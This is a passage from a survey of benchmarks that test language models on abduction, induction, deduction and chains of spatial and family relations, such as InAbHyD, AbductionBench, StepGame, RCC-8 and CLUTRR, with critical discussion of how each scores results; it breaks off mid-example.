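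Abduction can be used to infer an unstated category membership from observed properties. Suppose gergits are dalpists, gergits are rainy, and dalpists are liquid and brown. If Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown, the expected hypothesis is that she is a gergit, which explains all three properties. The hypothesis that she is a dalpist would explain why she is liquid and brown but not why she is rainy.

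Recovering a hidden property of a concept requires induction. Suppose rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The expected hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy. The program can also hide the link between a concept and the one above it, and Sun and Saparov count recovering that link as requiring both induction and abduction.

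As in PrOntoQA, the invented names keep a system from using outside knowledge. Many sets of hypotheses explain the observations, but the program arranges the question so that one set is the simplest.

### Scoring an explanation for simplicity

InAbHyD measures accuracy in two ways. An answer is weakly correct if its hypotheses explain every observation, and strongly correct if its hypotheses are exactly the hidden axioms. In the example about rain, the hypotheses "rompuses are rainy", "sarpers are rainy" and "Jerry is rainy" would be weakly but not strongly correct.

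It's debatable whether that answer is worse. Nobody in the example has observed a gergit, yet the expected hypothesis implies that gergits are rainy too. The three narrower hypotheses don't risk being wrong about gergits. A model therefore scores higher on strong accuracy if it prefers general rules.

A third measure, the quality score, gives partial credit to explanations that work but are more complicated than necessary. Let n(h) be the number of times the proofs of the observations use hypothesis h. If H is the system's set of hypotheses and H\* is the expected set, with |H| and |H\*| members, then

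q(H) = (Σ n(h) / |H|) / (Σ n(h\*) / |H\*|).

The score is the average use of the system's hypotheses divided by the average use of the expected ones, or zero if any observation remains unexplained.

Sun and Saparov illustrate the score with real animals. The expected hypotheses are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. The proofs use each of them three times, or nine times in total. Suppose a system gives these five hypotheses instead:

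| Hypothesis | Times used |
|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rats are mammals | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | 1 |

The five hypotheses are used ten times in total, so the quality is (10/5) / (9/3) = 2/3, or about 0.67. The system loses credit for treating rats and squirrels separately and for adding a rule about cats that the rule about mammals already covers.

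To check the score against human judgement, Sun and Saparov asked three people with graduate-level science or engineering degrees to choose the best of three explanations for each of 100 questions. The majority's choice had the highest quality score 79% of the time. A simple rule based on length matched the majority's choice 51% of the time, and random choice would match it 33% of the time. Sun and Saparov told the judges to favour concise explanations, so the agreement shows that the score measures concision reasonably well, but not that people would prefer the same explanations without that instruction.

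### Explanations that work but are not the simplest

When a question had one hidden axiom and a tree of height 1, every model scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. Scores generally fell as trees grew taller. With several hidden axioms, most models' scores fell from above 80% to below 50% when the height rose from 1 to 2.

The number of hypotheses to find can't explain this drop, because the average rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. If a model had an independent chance of finding each hypothesis and got 80% of the questions right at height 1, it should still get about 77% right at height 2. Sun and Saparov attribute the drop to the way the hypotheses interact with one another and with the shape of the tree. When a tree has only one concept, a model doesn't have to choose how general a rule should be. With two levels, it has to work out whether each property belongs to the upper concept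 or to one below it, while several sets of observations are mixed together.

An updated version of the paper includes GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3. Both did better than Llama 3 70B at every tree height. They could usually explain all the observations, but often not in the simplest way. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on short trees, while their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew taller.

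Sun and Saparov read the answers and found mistakes that partly explain this gap. Models sometimes added a narrow rule next to a general one that already covered it, or repeated an observation as its own explanation. Neither mistake leaves anything unexplained, so both lower strong accuracy without lowering weak accuracy. More serious mistakes included using names that were not in the question and reversing the relation between two concepts, such as writing that rompuses are dalpists when the evidence showed that dalpists are rompuses.

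Eight worked examples raised strong accuracy on trees of heights 3 and 4 when the trees in the examples were as tall as the one in the question, but eight examples with trees of height 1 made no significant difference. The models evidently needed examples of choosing between levels, which a tree with a single concept cannot provide. Training the small model Qwen3-4B on InAbHyD questions raised its strong accuracy by 11 points at height 1 but by only 1.5 points at height 4.

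### Recognising an explanation and writing one

*AbductionBench* covers 27 datasets in ten areas, including medicine, crime stories, formal logic and computer faults. Salimi and colleagues tested eight language models on 50 questions from each dataset. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released.

Some datasets appear in two forms, one with a list of explanations to choose from and one without. The models averaged 84.5% on ART when they chose an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. This is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the difference because another language model marked each written answer against a single reference explanation. If the reference is that a couple went cycling, an answer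 that they went hiking could explain the observations just as well but still be marked wrong.

The April survey had used a more lenient standard for the same task, with a language model judging whether each explanation validly linked the observations. GPT-5.4 met that standard on 94% of the stories, and even a model with 3 billion parameters met it on 65%.

Medical diagnosis provides better evidence of a real difference, because one disease is usually not an acceptable substitute for another. In the April survey, Salimi and colleagues gave models patient descriptions from the DDXPlus dataset. GPT-5.4 included the correct diagnosis in its top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked a list of possible diagnoses, but in only 63% when it had to name three without a list. The marking could still have widened this gap somewhat, since it rejected names broader or narrower than the reference diagnosis.

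### When writing out the steps helps

In 21 of the AbductionBench datasets, the model gets all the evidence at once. Salimi and colleagues asked for each answer both directly and after a chain of thought. The chain of thought tended to help when the explanation depended on linking several premises. On ProofWriter's missing-fact task, it raised the score of the small model Gemma 4 E2B from 15% to 53%.

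Thinking for longer often lowered scores when the model had to propose an open-ended hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Luna's score for suggesting mechanisms in materials science fell from 77% to 65%. The marking method may have contributed here too, because a model that thinks for longer might reach a reasonable hypothesis that differs from the reference answer.

Some of the largest gains are doubtful. The small model Qwen 3.5 4B improved from 13% to 68% on NeuLR, another missing-fact test. But the Qwen models often failed to complete their chains of thought in the required form, and the scores include only completed answers. If the models failed more often on hard questions, the chain-of-thought scores would be too high. The comparison is also limited more generally because asking for a direct answer doesn't prevent a model from doing some reasoning internally.

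Models were generally less accurate when they wrote longer chains of thought. On short questions, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 79% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53% when it wrote eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 74% at six steps to 48% at twelve. Gemma 4 31B needed more steps to do well. Its accuracy rose from 18% at one step to 79% at six, then also declined.

This does not show that extra steps cause mistakes. Models probably write more when a question is hard, and they would be wrong more often on hard questions anyway. Salimi and colleagues found the same decline within groups of questions of similar length, but a short question can still be difficult. A better test would compare long and short chains that the same model wrote for the same question. An experimenter could also stop the chain at different points and ask for an answer each time.

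### What the written steps contain

Salimi and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to divide the chains of thought into steps and rate them. In three of the larger models, chains that led to correct answers used an average of 72% of the observations in the question, while those that led to wrong answers used 61%. The chains that led to correct answers also compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly.

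Other differences were larger but less informative. In correct chains, 72% of the steps helped to reach the answer, compared with 19% in incorrect chains. The rater judged whether a step was helpful by comparing it with the reference answer, so steps in a chain that led to that answer would seem more helpful. Whether a chain started from the evidence or from a guess made almost no difference. Incorrect chains had more unresolved contradictions from their first steps onwards. Salimi and colleagues checked samples of the ratings by hand but did not measure their accuracy systematically.

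The answer sometimes does not follow from the written steps. In one mystery, somebody stabs a customer in a department store fitting room. GPT-5.6 Luna worked through when people came and went, and called the actual murderer, Justin Tanner, a likely suspect. It then answered that Ed Puckett did it, without giving any argument against Tanner. In another case, a dancer dies from a blowgun dart, and the suspects are Homer and Clara. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended its chain by considering whether Homer had the opportunity, then answered Clara, which was correct. If only the answers were marked, the second chain would get full credit and the first would get none, even though the first had named the murderer as a likely suspect.

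### Evidence that arrives in pieces

In six of the 27 datasets, the model starts without all the evidence, as doctors and detectives usually do. In one, the evidence arrives in a fixed order, and in the other five the model has to ask for it. For all six, Salimi and colleagues ran each case once and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, except in Gemini 3.8 Flash, where they could only set it to the minimum. The scores therefore reflect quick answers and don't show how well a reasoning model could do.

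The fixed-order test uses AthenaBench, in which a model must name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. The model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, it named the same group after every turn.

The first answer was usually wrong, so keeping it was usually a mistake. The final scores imply that the first answer was wrong in about 326 runs. Only seven of those runs ended with the right answer, while two others went from right to wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 24% after the first turn to 30% after the last, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 40% to 44%. The other six models finished with the same accuracy they had after the first turn.

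Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to stick to an explanation formed from the first evidence. Lack of knowledge could produce the same pattern. A model that knows little about a group may not recognise it however much evidence it receives, and would have no good reason to switch to it. Changing answers more often did not help the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, which changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never found the right group. To separate anchoring from ignorance, an experimenter could give the same model all the evidence at once and see whether its accuracy rose.

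When models had to ask for evidence, their requests became less relevant over time. The share of relevant requests fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Harder cases tend to last longer, so they make up more of the later steps, which probably explains some of the decline.

Runs that began with a relevant request ended with the correct diagnosis or other final answer 40% of the time, compared with 17% for the others. A model that understands the case is likely to do better at both choosing a first question and reaching the answer, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. The rating also depended on whether a request moved the investigation towards the correct answer. A question that ruled out a serious alternative could be good abductive practice, but a rater who already knew the answer might have missed its value.

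## Chains of spatial and family relations

Relation composition means deriving the relation between two things from their relations to a third. If the attic is above the bedroom and the bedroom is above the cellar, then the attic is above the cellar. This is a form of deduction, and the chain can be any length, so a tester can make questions harder by adding links.

Task 19 of bAbI, called path finding, uses short chains. In an example from Weston and colleagues, the kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of it, and the question is how to get from the den to the kitchen. Put the hallway at (0, 0), the kitchen at (0, 1) and the den at (1, 0). Subtracting the den's position from the kitchen's gives

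(0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1),

which is one step west and one step north. The expected answer is "west, north". The subtraction does not settle the order, because "north, west" adds up to the same displacement. But going north from the den leads to (1, 1), and the story mentions no room there. A system therefore has to find a route through rooms that exist.

Composition can also leave the answer open. If A and C are both to the left of B, A could be to the left of C, to the right of C or level with it. Some question writers avoid this by fixing the distances, so that every question has one answer. Others ask for all the relations that remain possible.

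### Positional reasoning and path finding in bAbI

Task 17, positional reasoning, is about coloured shapes. In one story, a triangle is to the right of a blue square, and a red square is on top of the blue square. The question is whether the red square is to the left of the triangle, and the answer is "yes", assuming "on top of" means directly above.

The fully extended Memory Network of 2015 failed both positional reasoning and path finding, even with 10,000 training questions. With the usual 1,000, it scored 65% on positional reasoning and 36% on path finding when trained on each task separately. The 36% is arguably the better result because it is further above chance. Positional questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives about 50%. A two-step route can start in four directions and continue in three without turning back, which makes 12 possible answers, so guessing gives about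 8%, the same as the LSTM's score.

Weston and colleagues thought path finding and positional reasoning both required a general search algorithm, which their network lacked. It looked up one sentence after another and could not go back if a choice led to a dead end. This explanation is plausible for path finding, where a room can have several exits, but less so for positional reasoning, because those questions depend on only one or two sentences.

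Lee and colleagues nearly solved both tasks later in 2015 using tensor products, and other networks later did too. *StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) compared six networks trained on 10,000 questions per task. Five of them scored at least 97% on positional reasoning and 93% on path finding.

However, Shi and colleagues found that 23% of the test questions on positional reasoning also appeared in the training data. For path finding, 80% of the test questions matched a training question in both the question and the sentences needed to answer it. A network that could pick out the relevant sentences could therefore score about 80% on path finding by memorising. Memorising can't fully explain the best networks' path-finding score of 99.98%, because they must also have answered nearly all of the other questions correctly.

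### StepGame's longer chains

Shi and colleagues built StepGame to remove these weaknesses. A program writes each question as follows:

1. It picks k + 1 letters and links them in a chain. Each of the k links is one of eight directions: up, down, left, right and the four diagonals.
2. It picks two of the letters for the question.
3. It turns each link into a sentence, using templates from paid workers who had described pictures, and shuffles the sentences.

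Every link moves exactly one square, so each question has one answer, either one of the eight directions or "overlap". A and C overlap if both are to the left of B. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) points out that this design also limits how complex the questions can be.

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give an example with five links, here in simpler words:

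- E is directly above W.
- E is to the upper right of I.
- W is to the upper left of C.
- Y is to the left of L.
- Y is below C.

The question is where E is in relation to Y. Going from Y up to C adds (0, 1), from C to W adds (−1, 1), and from W up to E adds (0, 1). The total is (−1, 3), so E is to the upper left of Y. The sentences about I and L are not needed.

This question has five links but takes only three steps, because the program picked two letters that are not at the ends of the chain. If every pair is equally likely, a question with ten links needs four steps on average, and only one in 55 needs all ten. Cohn and Blackwell (2026) also warn in *QSTRBench* that many of the ten-link questions are easier than they look.

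Shi and colleagues trained the networks on chains of up to five links without distractors. For the test, they added three kinds of distractor: branches leading off the chain, separate chains, and extra links that form another route between two letters on the chain. The table shows the results for four of the networks, including their own, TP-MANN.

| Network | 1 link | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
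| TP-MANN | 86% | 60% | 50% | 31% | 29% | 21% |
| TPR-RNN | 70% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| Universal Transformer | 45% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Relation Network | 23% | 17% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 11% |

Guessing would score about 11%. All four networks had scored at least 93% on both bAbI tasks, so those scores were of little use in predicting how they would handle longer stories in more varied language. But the table does not separate the effect of length from that of distractors, which the networks had not seen in training. A question with one link requires no composition, so the Relation Network's 23% must have a cause other than difficulty with composition.

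### Faulty sentences and a perfect score

Some of the errors came from the questions themselves. Li and colleagues found that 14 of StepGame's 214 templates were wrong. Several swap the two letters, so the text puts B to the right of A when the recorded relation has A to the right of B. Another uses one letter twice and leaves out the other.

Without distractors, 8% of the one-link questions and 54% of the ten-link questions contain a faulty sentence, compared with 20% and 74% with distractors. Accuracy would therefore fall as the number of links grows, even for a system that read every sentence correctly. The faults probably matter less for networks trained on StepGame than for language models that take the sentences at face value, because the trained networks can learn what some of the faulty sentences are supposed to mean.

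After correcting or removing the faulty sentences, Li and colleagues wrote a program that recognises each template, converts it into a displacement and adds up the displacements. It answered all 1,000 of their test questions correctly. Since the program was written for these templates, its score is evidence that the corrected questions are consistent, but not that the program can handle new wording. When a large version of GPT-3 translated the sentences instead, the system made only two errors. In one sentence, GPT-3 translated a position between 2 and 3 on a clock face as "right" instead of "upper right".

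GPT-4 did much worse when it had to do the reasoning itself:

| Method | 1 link | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 100% | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| With a chain of thought | not tested | 80% | 85% | 65% |
| With a search for the route first | not tested | not tested | 90% | 95% |

In the chain-of-thought method, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 worked examples in which each step finds the next link, restates its direction and calculates the new coordinates. In the last method, GPT-4 first searched for a route between the two letters, keeping up to three partial routes at a time. With only 20 questions per length, small differences could be due to chance, but GPT-4 answered six more questions correctly at ten links when it used the search. This supports the view that such questions require search. However, the examples supplied the whole procedure, including the coordinates,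 so GPT-4 only had to follow it.

DecompSR, a successor to StepGame that corrects some of its faults, has chains of up to 100 steps. According to Cohn and Blackwell, changes in wording had little effect on the language models tested, though the models did worse in Swedish than in English or Hindi. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer, even when a model only translated the sentences and a conventional program did the reasoning, as one would expect, since every extra sentence is another chance for a translation error.

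SpartQA (Mirzaee et al., 2021) has shorter chains but more kinds of relation. It combines directions with distances and with relations such as touching or being inside something, so adding up displacements would not be enough to solve it.

### Which way is the lake?

A model might fail on a long chain because it can't handle even one direction reliably. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, tested 28 models on 5,760 questions that don't require composition. For example, if someone is walking along the east shore of a lake, the model has to say that the lake is to the west.

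OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 92%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A year earlier, the best model on the first version of the test scored 60%. Cohn and Blackwell changed details that should not affect the answer, such as whether the person was walking or unicycling, and whether the question used "he" or "she". These changes affected the accuracy of many models, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar wording.

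Most of o1's errors came from one of the six question templates, the one about a road instead of a lake, park or island. It scored 55% on that template, and since each template produced the same number of questions, it must have scored about 99% on the other five. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that the road wording could be ambiguous, because the question could be about which way the road runs. So o1 was probably more reliable than its overall score suggests. Cohn and Blackwell suspected that GPT-4.5 had been trained on the test, because it got every road question wrong and every other question right.

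### When several relations remain possible

Researchers who study qualitative space use calculi, each of which has a fixed set of relations and rules for combining them. The best known is probably RCC-8, the Region Connection Calculus with eight relations. Exactly one of the following holds between any two regions x and y:

- They are disconnected.
- They touch at the boundary but share no interior.
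- They partly overlap.
- They are equal.
- x is inside y and touches its boundary.
- x is inside y and doesn't touch its boundary.
- y is inside x and touches its boundary.
- y is inside x and doesn't touch its boundary.

A composition table lists the relations that can follow from each pair of relations. Suppose a park touches a town at the boundary, and the town partly overlaps a flood zone. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) lists five possibilities for this combination. The park could be disconnected from the flood zone, touch it, partly overlap it, or lie inside it with or without touching its boundary. The other three relations would put the whole flood zone within the park, which is impossible because part of the town is in the flood zone and none of it is in the park.

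In *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) asked six language models for the 49 entries of this table that do not involve equality, and repeated each question 30 times. They scored each answer by dividing the number of relations it shared with the correct answer by the total number of different relations in the two answers. A model that gave only three of the five possibilities for the park would score 0.6.

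Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 0.69, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, with 0.33. Guessing gives about 0.31. When Cohn and Blackwell replaced the names of the relations with invented words but kept the definitions, Claude's score fell to 0.58 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell to 0.25. The other four models also did worse. The models had evidently relied on training data about RCC-8, although Claude could still infer a good deal from the definitions alone.

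Claude also named "inside" relations more often than the corresponding "contains" relations, although a correct table has equal numbers of both. A system that worked strictly from the definitions would name both equally often.

Khalid and colleagues made the task easier by putting the composition table in the question, but harder by linking the two regions through several paths. Each path rules out some relations, and the model has to find a relation that every path allows. For example, if one path leaves "touching" and "partly overlapping", and another leaves "partly overlapping" and "equal", the regions must partly overlap.

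OpenAI's o3-mini answered 90% of the questions correctly when there was one path of nine links, 48% when there were two such paths, and 30% when there were three. Guessing would get 12.5% right. The drop is too large to be explained only by longer questions giving the model more chances to make a mistake. If o3-mini had a 90% chance of handling each path correctly, it would get all three right about 73% of the time.

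A single path that leads to only one answer may also be unusually easy. For example, if every link but one is "equal", the answer is the relation in the remaining link. Khalid and colleagues found that reasoning models exploited such paths. The 90% figure is therefore weaker evidence of composition than the length of the path suggests.

In *QSTRBench*, published in May 2026, Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models on nine calculi for space and time. Of the 1,806 questions, 1,602 ask for a composition. The others ask for the reverse of a relation or for the relations it can change into directly. Every model did better than guessing, but none could consistently answer all the questions.

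The easiest calculus was the one for the order of two points in time, which has only three relations. The hardest was RCC-22, an extension of RCC-8 with 22 relations. The number of relations can't be the only source of difficulty, because a calculus for time intervals and their durations has 25 relations and was easier than RCC-22.

### Family stories

Family relations form chains too. In *CLUTRR*, a program generates short stories and asks how two of the people in them are related. One of the stories, by Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, is about Frank, who goes to the park with his father Brett and then phones his brother Boyd. Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Brett and Jim are related, and the answer takes two steps:

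1. Brett is Frank's father and Boyd is Frank's brother, so Brett is Boyd's father.
2. Brett is Boyd's father and Boyd is Jim's father, so Brett is Jim's grandfather.

The story does not contain the rules for these steps. A system has to learn them from other stories and then apply them, so the task combines induction with deduction. (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, even use it to test abduction.)

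To write a question, the program creates a random family and picks a relation to ask about. It then repeatedly replaces a relation with two others that imply it, such as "grandfather" with "father of the father", until it has k facts. Paid workers wrote about 6,000 passages covering one to three facts each, and the program joins these passages to make longer stories.

Sinha and colleagues trained networks on stories with two or three facts, or with two to four, and tested them on stories with up to ten. They also trained a graph network, which received the facts as a graph of people and relations instead of as text. All the networks became less accurate as the stories got longer, but the graph network did much better than the text networks. Adding stories with four facts to the training data helped every network, especially the graph network.

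In these tests, the text networks struggled mainly with reading the stories, which used passages they had not seen in training. When Sinha and colleagues used the same passages for training and testing, but still tested new combinations of relations, the text networks did about as well as the graph network.

Extra facts caused a different problem. The table shows results for stories whose chains have two or three facts.

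| Extra facts in training | Extra facts in the test | LSTM with attention | BERT with an LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58% | 67% | 100% |
| None | Another route between people on the chain | 76% | 66% | 24% |
| None | A branch off the chain | 70% | 55% | 51% |
| None | People unconnected to the chain | 49% | 50% | 80% |
| Another route | Another route | 67% | 57% | 98% |

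The graph network scored 100% without extra facts but only 24% when there was another route. It had therefore not learned a method that works for any family diagram, even with short chains. After training on diagrams with another route, it scored 98%, so it could learn to handle them. The LSTM did better with some kinds of extra facts, perhaps because they gave clues about people's genders. For example, knowing that Jim is male rules out "granddaughter".

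People also find the longer stories difficult. Paid workers with limited time answered more than 70% of questions correctly on stories with up to three facts, but only 40–50% on stories with four to six. Trained people with unlimited time answered every question correctly.

*PBEBench* (2025) reports results for newer open models not trained on CLUTRR stories. Reasoning models did only slightly better than other models. The two gpt-oss models did best at medium reasoning effort, mainly because at higher effort they more often failed to finish their chains of thought. Such models have already learned from ordinary text that a father's father is a grandfather. CLUTRR therefore tests whether they can read the stories and apply family rules, but it is no longer a good test of whether they can discover those rules.

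### Learned rules and memorised combinations

A system can answer a question with three family facts by memorising the answer for each combination of three relations, or by learning what follows from each pair of relations and applying that knowledge twice. CLUTRR's passages cover 58 combinations of two facts and 236 of three. A system that knows the pairs can follow a chain of any length, but one that memorises whole chains needs a new and larger list for each length. StepGame allows 32,768 sequences of five directions and more than a billion of ten.

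A system that has only memorised whole chains should do well up to the longest chains in its training data, then drop suddenly to about the level of guessing. A system that combines relations in pairs should stay accurate at every length if it does so perfectly. If it sometimes makes mistakes, its accuracy should decline gradually as chains get longer.

TP-MANN trained on StepGame chains of up to five links, and its accuracy fell only slightly beyond that length, from 31% with five links to 29% with six. This is evidence against memorised chains, but not strong evidence of a reliable rule, because accuracy had already fallen from 86% with one link to 31% with five. Most five-link questions take fewer than five steps, so if TP-MANN had an 86% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake made the answer wrong, it would score about 71% on them, more than twice its actual score. It probably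 also had trouble finding the relevant sentences in longer stories with more distractors.

Testing new combinations of the same number of relations is a cleaner way to detect memorisation, because the stories don't get longer. Sinha and colleagues kept some combinations of three relations out of the training data, and the graph network still answered questions about them almost perfectly. It must have learned something about how relations combine, even though its accuracy fell on longer chains.

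Directions can be added in any order, since going up and then right leads to the same place as going right and then up. A network that has found the relevant sentences in StepGame can therefore add up the directions without following the chain in order. Order does matter for family relations. A man's wife's father is his father-in-law, but his father's wife is his mother or stepmother. High accuracy on long family chains would therefore be better evidence than high accuracy on StepGame that a system can keep track of the order in which relations combine.

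## Whether the three forms measure separate abilities

Several studies have ranked deduction, induction and abduction by how well language models do at each, and the rankings conflict. *Towards LOGIGLUE* (Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2023) ranks abduction first, deduction second and induction last. *Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models have more trouble with deduction than with induction. A survey by Salimi and colleagues (April 2026) pooled published results and found median accuracies of 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction.

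### What went into each ranking

LogiGLUE is a collection of 24 existing datasets. Luo and colleagues compared the three forms on the twelve datasets they had set aside for testing: eight deductive, three inductive and only one abductive. Abduction ranked first entirely because of the questions about people in AbductionRules, on which GPT-4 scored 99%. If they had used ProofWriter's missing-fact questions instead, abduction would probably have come last, since even GPT-5.4 failed most of those in 2026. Abduction barely led for another model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which scored 52% on AbductionRules and averaged 51% on the eight deductive datasets.

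Induction came last mainly because of two datasets. GPT-4 scored 72% on a set of logical arguments but 9% on CLUTRR and 1.3% on bAbI's basic induction task. Flan-T5, which has under a billion parameters, scored 56% on the same bAbI task, though GPT-4 was probably not worse at induction. Luo and colleagues noticed that an earlier GPT model often replied to CLUTRR and bAbI questions that the answer could not be determined. That reply to the question about Greg the swan is defensible, but it gets no marks. If GPT-4 replied the same way, its 1.3% mostly reflects how often it declined to give an uncertain answer.

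Training also changed the ranking of the three forms. After Luo and colleagues trained Flan-T5 on the collection's ten other datasets, its AbductionRules score rose from 4% to 96%, so abduction went from its worst form to its best. Its CLUTRR score rose from 16% to 100%, but its score on bAbI induction fell from 56% to 13%. The training data included other versions of AbductionRules and CLUTRR but nothing from bAbI.

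Salimi and colleagues calculated their medians from three studies, with ten deductive datasets, nine abductive ones and four inductive ones. One of the studies had no inductive questions, so the medians cover different mixes of models as well as different questions. The inductive results include those of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which averaged 3% in one study. In that study, GPT-4 scored 74% on induction, 55% on deduction and 12% on abduction.

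Salimi and colleagues also paired results from the same model and method, so differences between models could not explain a gap in accuracy. In most pairs, deductive accuracy was high and abductive accuracy was below 50%. The deductive and abductive questions could still have differed in difficulty. Salimi and colleagues advise caution because few studies have tested the same models on several forms of reasoning.

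### The same sums, scored in three ways

Cheng and colleagues kept the subject matter the same. One of their tasks is addition in unfamiliar number bases. In the deductive version, the question states the base, so 36 + 33 in base 8 is 71, because 6 + 3 makes nine, which is one eight and one left over.

The inductive version hides the base and gives eight solved sums, such as 76 + 76 = 174. One solved sum is enough to find the base. In this example, the last digits add up to 12 and the answer ends in 4, so the base must divide 12 − 4 = 8. The base must also be greater than 7, because 7 appears as a digit, so it is 8.

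The table shows how GPT-4 did when it was told the base, when it answered directly from the examples, and when it wrote a program from the examples for a computer to run.

| Base | Told the base | Answers from examples | Writes a program from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0% | 25.5% | 100% |
| 9 | 69.7% | 26.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 54.5% | 100% |
| 11 | 55.1% | 26.4% | 100% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 43.1% | 100% |

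Induction looks harder than deduction if one scores the direct answers, and easier if one scores the programs. Cheng and colleagues scored the programs because a direct answer requires both finding the base and adding in it. This is reasonable, but it means that a computer does the arithmetic without error in the inductive task, while the deductive task gets no such help. They also said that they were locating the step where models lose marks, not directly comparing two abilities.

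The order also depended on the model. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 71% in base 8 when told the base, but its programs scored 0%.

A task about furniture positions shows how a deductive score can be too low for reasons unrelated to deduction. The question describes a room 500 units wide and 500 long, with a chair to the east of the middle, and the model has to give the chair's coordinates. The expected answer is (500, 250), which puts the chair against the wall, but the question doesn't specify that position. GPT-4 scored 12% with the ordinary compass directions, and 100% when given eight worked examples.

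*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares deduction and abduction more directly. It uses 216 questions of each form, written with the same 27 sets of terms, such as balls, being white and having been in the bag. For each question, the model chooses a statement, its negation or "neither". Without worked examples, a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 72% on deduction and 42% on abduction.

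Most of this gap comes from the half of each set where the expected answer is "neither". On that half, GPT-4 got 48 of the 108 deduction questions right and none of the 108 abduction questions. On the other half, it got all 108 deduction questions and 90 of the 108 abduction questions right.

In the abductive questions marked "neither", one of the other options always follows deductively. For example, given the rule that everything white was in the bag and the observation that these balls are white, it follows that the balls were in the bag. Abe and colleagues mark this wrong because having been in the bag would not explain why the balls are white. Their reason is sound, but it requires the model to reject a conclusion that must be true. Eight worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's score on the abductive set from 37% to 75%, which suggests that it had misunderstood the task, but the same examples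 lowered GPT-4's score to 29%.

### One family story, three labels

Luo and colleagues list CLUTRR, the set of family stories, as inductive. In their example, Timothy goes hunting with his son James, and James's brother John has become a senator. To work out that Timothy is John's father, a reader needs the rule that brothers have the same father. The form of reasoning depends on where that rule comes from:

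- If the question states the rule, the reader only has to apply it, which is deduction.
- If a network learned the rule from thousands of other stories, it did the induction in training. During the test it applies the rule, which is again deduction.
- If the rule is missing and the system has to propose it before it can reach an answer, some researchers call this abduction.

Cotnareanu and colleagues use "abduction" in the third sense. They include CLUTRR among datasets that lack some of the commonsense information needed for an answer. In their method, a conventional solver tries each problem, and a language model suggests statements to add when the solver gets stuck. One example asks whether an arctic fox's coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun. The solver needs the fact that white reflects sunlight, which is missing from the text. For CLUTRR, a useful addition would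 be a rule about brothers and fathers, whereas Peirce's hypothesis supplies a missing case under a known rule.

The second description fits CLUTRR best for a language model, which has already learned how family relationships work. The question about Greg's colour is different because the model has to make the inductive step during the test. It cannot learn in training what colour swans are in a particular bAbI story.

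Researchers also use different labels for the same step. Cheng and colleagues use "induction" for working out a function from examples. *LOGIDYNAMICS* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this step "abduction" and uses "induction" for answering directly without stating a pattern. It compares direct answers with a two-step method, called "abduction plus deduction", in which the model states a pattern and then applies it. The table shows average scores for ten models on List Functions and on grids of symbols with one symbol missing.

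| Questions | Direct answer | Pattern stated, then applied |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grids, multiple choice | 28.6% | 37.7% |
| Symbol grids, free answer | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| List Functions, multiple choice | 45.0% | 52.9% |
| List Functions, free answer | 43.9% | 40.9% |

Stating the pattern helped when there were options to choose from and hurt when there were none. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models often make mistakes when they try to apply a complicated rule exactly. A slightly wrong result may still be closest to the right option, but it is marked wrong when there are no options. By their definitions, induction would come out ahead or behind depending only on whether the tester supplied options.

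### Building the three forms from the same parts

One way to reduce such differences is to make all three kinds of question from the same material. Sheng, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capability of Language Models*, did this in a dataset called UniADILR. Each question gives a statement and a text, and the system has to pick the sentences that support the statement from among 10 to 20 distractors. It gets credit only for exactly the right sentences. With names in the style of the dataset, the three forms look like this:

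- Deduction: "Sam is a brimpus", supported by "Every vumpus is a brimpus" and "Sam is a vumpus".
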